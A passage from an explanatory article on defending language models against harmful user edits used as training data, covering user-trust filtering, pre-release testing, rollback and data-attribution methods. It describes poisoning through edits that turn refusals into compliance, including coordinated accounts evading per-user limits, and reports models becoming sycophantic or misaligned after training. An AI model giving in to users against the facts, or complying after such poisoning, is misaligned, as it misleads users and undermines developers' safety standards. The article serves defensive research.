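Judging users as well as examples removed most of the avoidable error from the first kind, but only 54 percent of the examples it discarded were bad. Filtering against the second kind did more harm than not filtering at all. Ju and colleagues suspect this happened because the classifier had no correctly labeled examples of such messages to learn from.

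That second column matches harmful edits more closely, because a user who writes harmful text into a reply is submitting it as a good reply. A company could reduce the problem by judging edits with a guard model trained on separate data. Ju and colleagues did something similar with 527 messages from real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot at the time. Considering a user's other messages again worked better than judging each message alone.

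More recent methods estimate how far to trust each person. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) allows negative trust scores, so training reverses the labels of someone who is consistently wrong. According to the paper, this fails when such people outnumber the rest. In the earlier example, where 240 users replaced a refusal with compliance and 60 did the opposite, the method could assign low trust scores to the 60. It can also override people who hold a legitimate minority view.

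Removing unreliable people can also change the safety standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6 percent of prompts. The company therefore needs its own written standard of harm, rather than whatever the remaining users agree on. If Robin's other edits are ordinary corrections, Robin would probably receive a high user-level score, and this edit would stay in the training data.

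### Learning style from edits and safety from other data

Users know better than the company how they want an email to sound, but they have no special authority over which requests a model should refuse. A developer can therefore train on edits that change tone, length or format, and take examples about refusals from trained reviewers. Under this rule, Robin's edit never enters the training set, even if screening can't establish whether the refusal was right. The nurse's edit goes to a reviewer, who can use it to write a proper training example.

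The rule takes up reviewers' time and delays what the model learns from the nurse. It also doesn't fully protect refusals, since harmless fine-tuning data can weaken them and added safety examples repair only part of the damage. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports the same trade-off for preference data, where DPO on two public datasets built by people trying to make good models improved general performance but made the models less resistant to certain harmful requests. No one seems to have tested this separation on edits.

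### Keeping an edit in one user's account

A company can avoid changing the shared model by storing what it learns from edits in each user's settings or memory, as PRELUDE does with written descriptions of preferences. Robin's edit could then affect only Robin's conversations. The company would still need to stop the system from storing a description such as "wants every request granted," which could weaken refusals for Robin without any change to the weights.

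This is the only safeguard researchers have tried on edits. The experiments described earlier showed that it can reduce editing, but the researchers didn't check whether the descriptions made replies less safe. The nurse's correction also helps nobody else, so the next nurse gets the same mistaken refusal. And the protection ends if the company later trains on saved conversations that include Robin's text labeled as the model's.

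### Testing the new model before release

Developers should run the same safety tests on a model trained on edits as on the model it replaces, but a model can score well overall and still be damaged. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) corrupted increasing shares of the preference labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels cut the reward signal by half but barely changed standard accuracy on pairs of replies.

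The wording of the test prompts matters too, because a harmful change may show up with one phrasing and not another. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, the version from before DPO still refused every time, but the later version complied in 95 percent of its replies.

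The company can also compare the new model with one trained without the edits. This is expensive, especially since each version needs several training runs, but it can reveal problems that reviewers can't see in individual edits.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions and then told it that its correct answers were wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent of the time afterward, although they found no examples of this behavior in the DPO data.

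In half of that data, a large model had written all the preferred replies and a small model all the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. DPO apparently passed on this difference even though the replies were about other things. A model trained on only this half gave in 35 percent of the time, and the rate was 0.6 percent when the researchers swapped the labels. SFT on the preferred replies raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

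Edit triples also have two writers, the user and the model. If the same effect occurs with human text, DPO on harmless edits could teach a model habits that screening each edit would not find. Comparing the model with one trained without the edits could reveal the change, but it would not reveal Robin's edit, because one example among thousands is unlikely to change a test score noticeably.

### Rolling back

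If the problem appears only after release, the company can restore the previous weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. This is quick if the company has kept the old model, but users lose the update's improvements. Restoring the weights doesn't change the log, so Robin's edit would go into the next training set unless someone finds and removes it. The company should also mark the edits made while the faulty model was in use, since users were correcting unusual drafts.

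Developers can make a more selective repair by having the model unlearn particular examples. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a method that finds the training data behind unsatisfactory replies and makes the model unlearn it, while trying not to change good replies. Like retraining on a cleaned log, this depends on finding the right examples.

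### Tracing a behavior to particular edits

The most direct way to measure an edit's effect is to retrain the model without it, but testing 50,000 edits this way would take 50,000 training runs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of this test need hundreds of runs.

Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. The developer goes through four steps:

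1. Choose a behavior and measure it with a number, φ, such as the log-probability of complying with a set of harmful requests.
2. Compute the gradient of φ, written ∇φ, which gives the rate at which φ rises as each weight increases.
3. Compute the gradient of the training loss on one edit z, written ∇ℓ(z).
4. Adjust for the rest of the training data with the Hessian, H, a table that describes how the total loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place and one edit can move them less.

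Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard formula:

$$I(z)=-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights and ∇φ is (2, 1), so raising the first weight increases compliance twice as fast as raising the second. For Robin's edit, ∇ℓ is (−3, 0), which means that training on it pushes the first weight up. If H has 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the influence of Robin's edit is:

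$$-\left[\frac{2\times(-3)}{2}+\frac{1\times 0}{4}\right]=3$$

For Sam's email edit, with a ∇ℓ of (0.2, −0.4), the same calculation gives −0.1. Giving Robin's edit more weight would make the model comply more, while giving Sam's more weight would have almost no effect.

For a real model, H would have more entries than any computer could store, so researchers approximate it. Gradient similarity leaves it out. The developer collects a few known bad examples, computes the gradient of the loss on them, and measures the angle between that gradient and the one for each edit:

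$$\cos\big(\nabla\ell(\text{bad examples}),\,\nabla\ell(z)\big)$$

The result is 1 if the two would change the weights in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. If the loss on the bad examples is −φ, Robin's edit scores 0.89 and Sam's scores 0.

An even faster method compares the model's internal activations with a direction that represents the unwanted behavior. Kowal and colleagues used it to score 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

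### How many harmful examples do these methods find?

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed harmful examples and more than 100 correct refusals of harmful requests into 41,573 ordinary examples. They used a guard model and human reviewers to find some of the harmful examples, then ranked the whole training set by gradient similarity to those. The table shows what each method's 100 most suspicious examples contained. The gradient similarity results are for Llama 3 8B.

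| Method | First test, 97 harmful examples hidden | Second test, about 65 hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 33 harmful, 67 harmless | 57 harmful, 43 harmless |
| WildGuard | 46 harmful, 54 harmless | 59 harmful, 41 harmless |
| Gradient similarity | 51 harmful, 49 harmless | 57 harmful, 43 harmless |

In the first test, where the harmful examples came from real users' conversations, gradient similarity found slightly more of them than the guard models Llama Guard and WildGuard did, but still missed almost half. Losing 49 harmless examples out of more than 41,000 matters little.

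Retraining without the 100 flagged examples helped much more in the second test than in the first. In the first, the retrained model gave harmful replies to 26 of 30 test prompts, down from 28, while a model trained on the ordinary data alone gave harmful replies to 20. In the second, the retrained model gave a harmful reply to 1 of 20 prompts, down from 10. The test sets are too small to show reliably which method is best.

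The harmless examples that these methods flag may be the ones that protect the model. Jiao and colleagues ran a similar test with and without correct refusals in the training data. On a detection scale where 1 is perfect, one gradient method's score fell from 0.63 to 0.37 when the refusals were present, while WildGuard's barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. A refusal of a dangerous request shares its subject and much of its style with a harmful answer, so the gradient method often confused the two. A developer who deleted everything it flagged could weaken the model's refusals further.

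Edit triples may make this mistake easier to avoid, because each one shows what the user changed. Goodfire's method uses this kind of difference. The researchers took 150 prompts that OLMo 2 had refused before DPO and complied with afterward, and computed the average difference between the model's activations on the two replies. They then scored each of the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the activation difference between its preferred and rejected replies matched the direction of that average. In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied and the rejected one refused, as in Robin's edit. Pairs in which the preferred reply refused ranked lowest.

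Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful replies by 63 percent. Swapping the labels on those pairs reduced them by 78 percent, with a small loss in math performance. Both changes made the model refuse slightly more safe requests. Swapping would turn Robin's edit into a useful example of when to refuse. But if the method flagged the nurse's edit by mistake, swapping would teach the model to refuse the nurse, so removal is safer when the developer isn't sure that a flagged edit is harmful.

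The biggest improvement came from removing whole groups. Twenty AI models had written the replies, and leaving out every pair that involved the four most suspicious models reduced harmful replies by 84 percent. The equivalent for user edits would be to leave out a group of linked accounts and retrain. Developers would need to choose the group carefully, because each of the four ranking methods Goodfire tried picked a different set of four models.

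Once the researchers had built Goodfire's method, using it to score the full dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an AI judge. The two more expensive methods worked better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

Attribution also works on labels from real people. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, searched a well-known preference dataset for pairs that had a harmful influence on a reward model. Human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabeled, so the other 53 would have been false alarms. The method depends on a separate set of trusted examples and can find only the kinds of error that those examples reveal.

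### When no small group is responsible

Attribution helps less when the harm comes from many examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this only to 40 percent, while removing a random fifth barely changed it. Training on a random 5 percent of the examples produced about the same misalignment as training on the full set, so a developer would have to find nearly all the bad examples. The attribution scores also worked less well for a different model, so a company may have to recompute them after each major change.

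Blank and colleagues had a similar problem with OLMo 3. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by a method like Goodfire's barely reduced the model's tendency to give in to users. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* also reports that filtering SFT data for safety often works surprisingly poorly. When filtering fails, the developer may have to change the training method or leave out all the edits.

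Developers can also filter out most of a dataset and still have enough left to train on. *Concept Influence* tested this on Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote the assistant's replies. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 percent but made harmful replies slightly more common. Training on only the 5 percent that an activation-based filter rated safest gave about the same score, with substantially less harmful behavior. Of these tests, this one is the closest to training on user edits because ordinary people wrote the replies, though they wrote them from scratch instead of editing a model's.

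If only Robin makes such an edit and the screen misses it, attribution will probably miss it too, but one example is unlikely to do much damage. A few hundred similar edits from different accounts are more dangerous, because they can stay within every limit on individual users. However, they would all push the model in the same direction, which gives attribution a better chance of ranking them together. The developer could then leave out the whole group, retrain, and check whether the refusals return.
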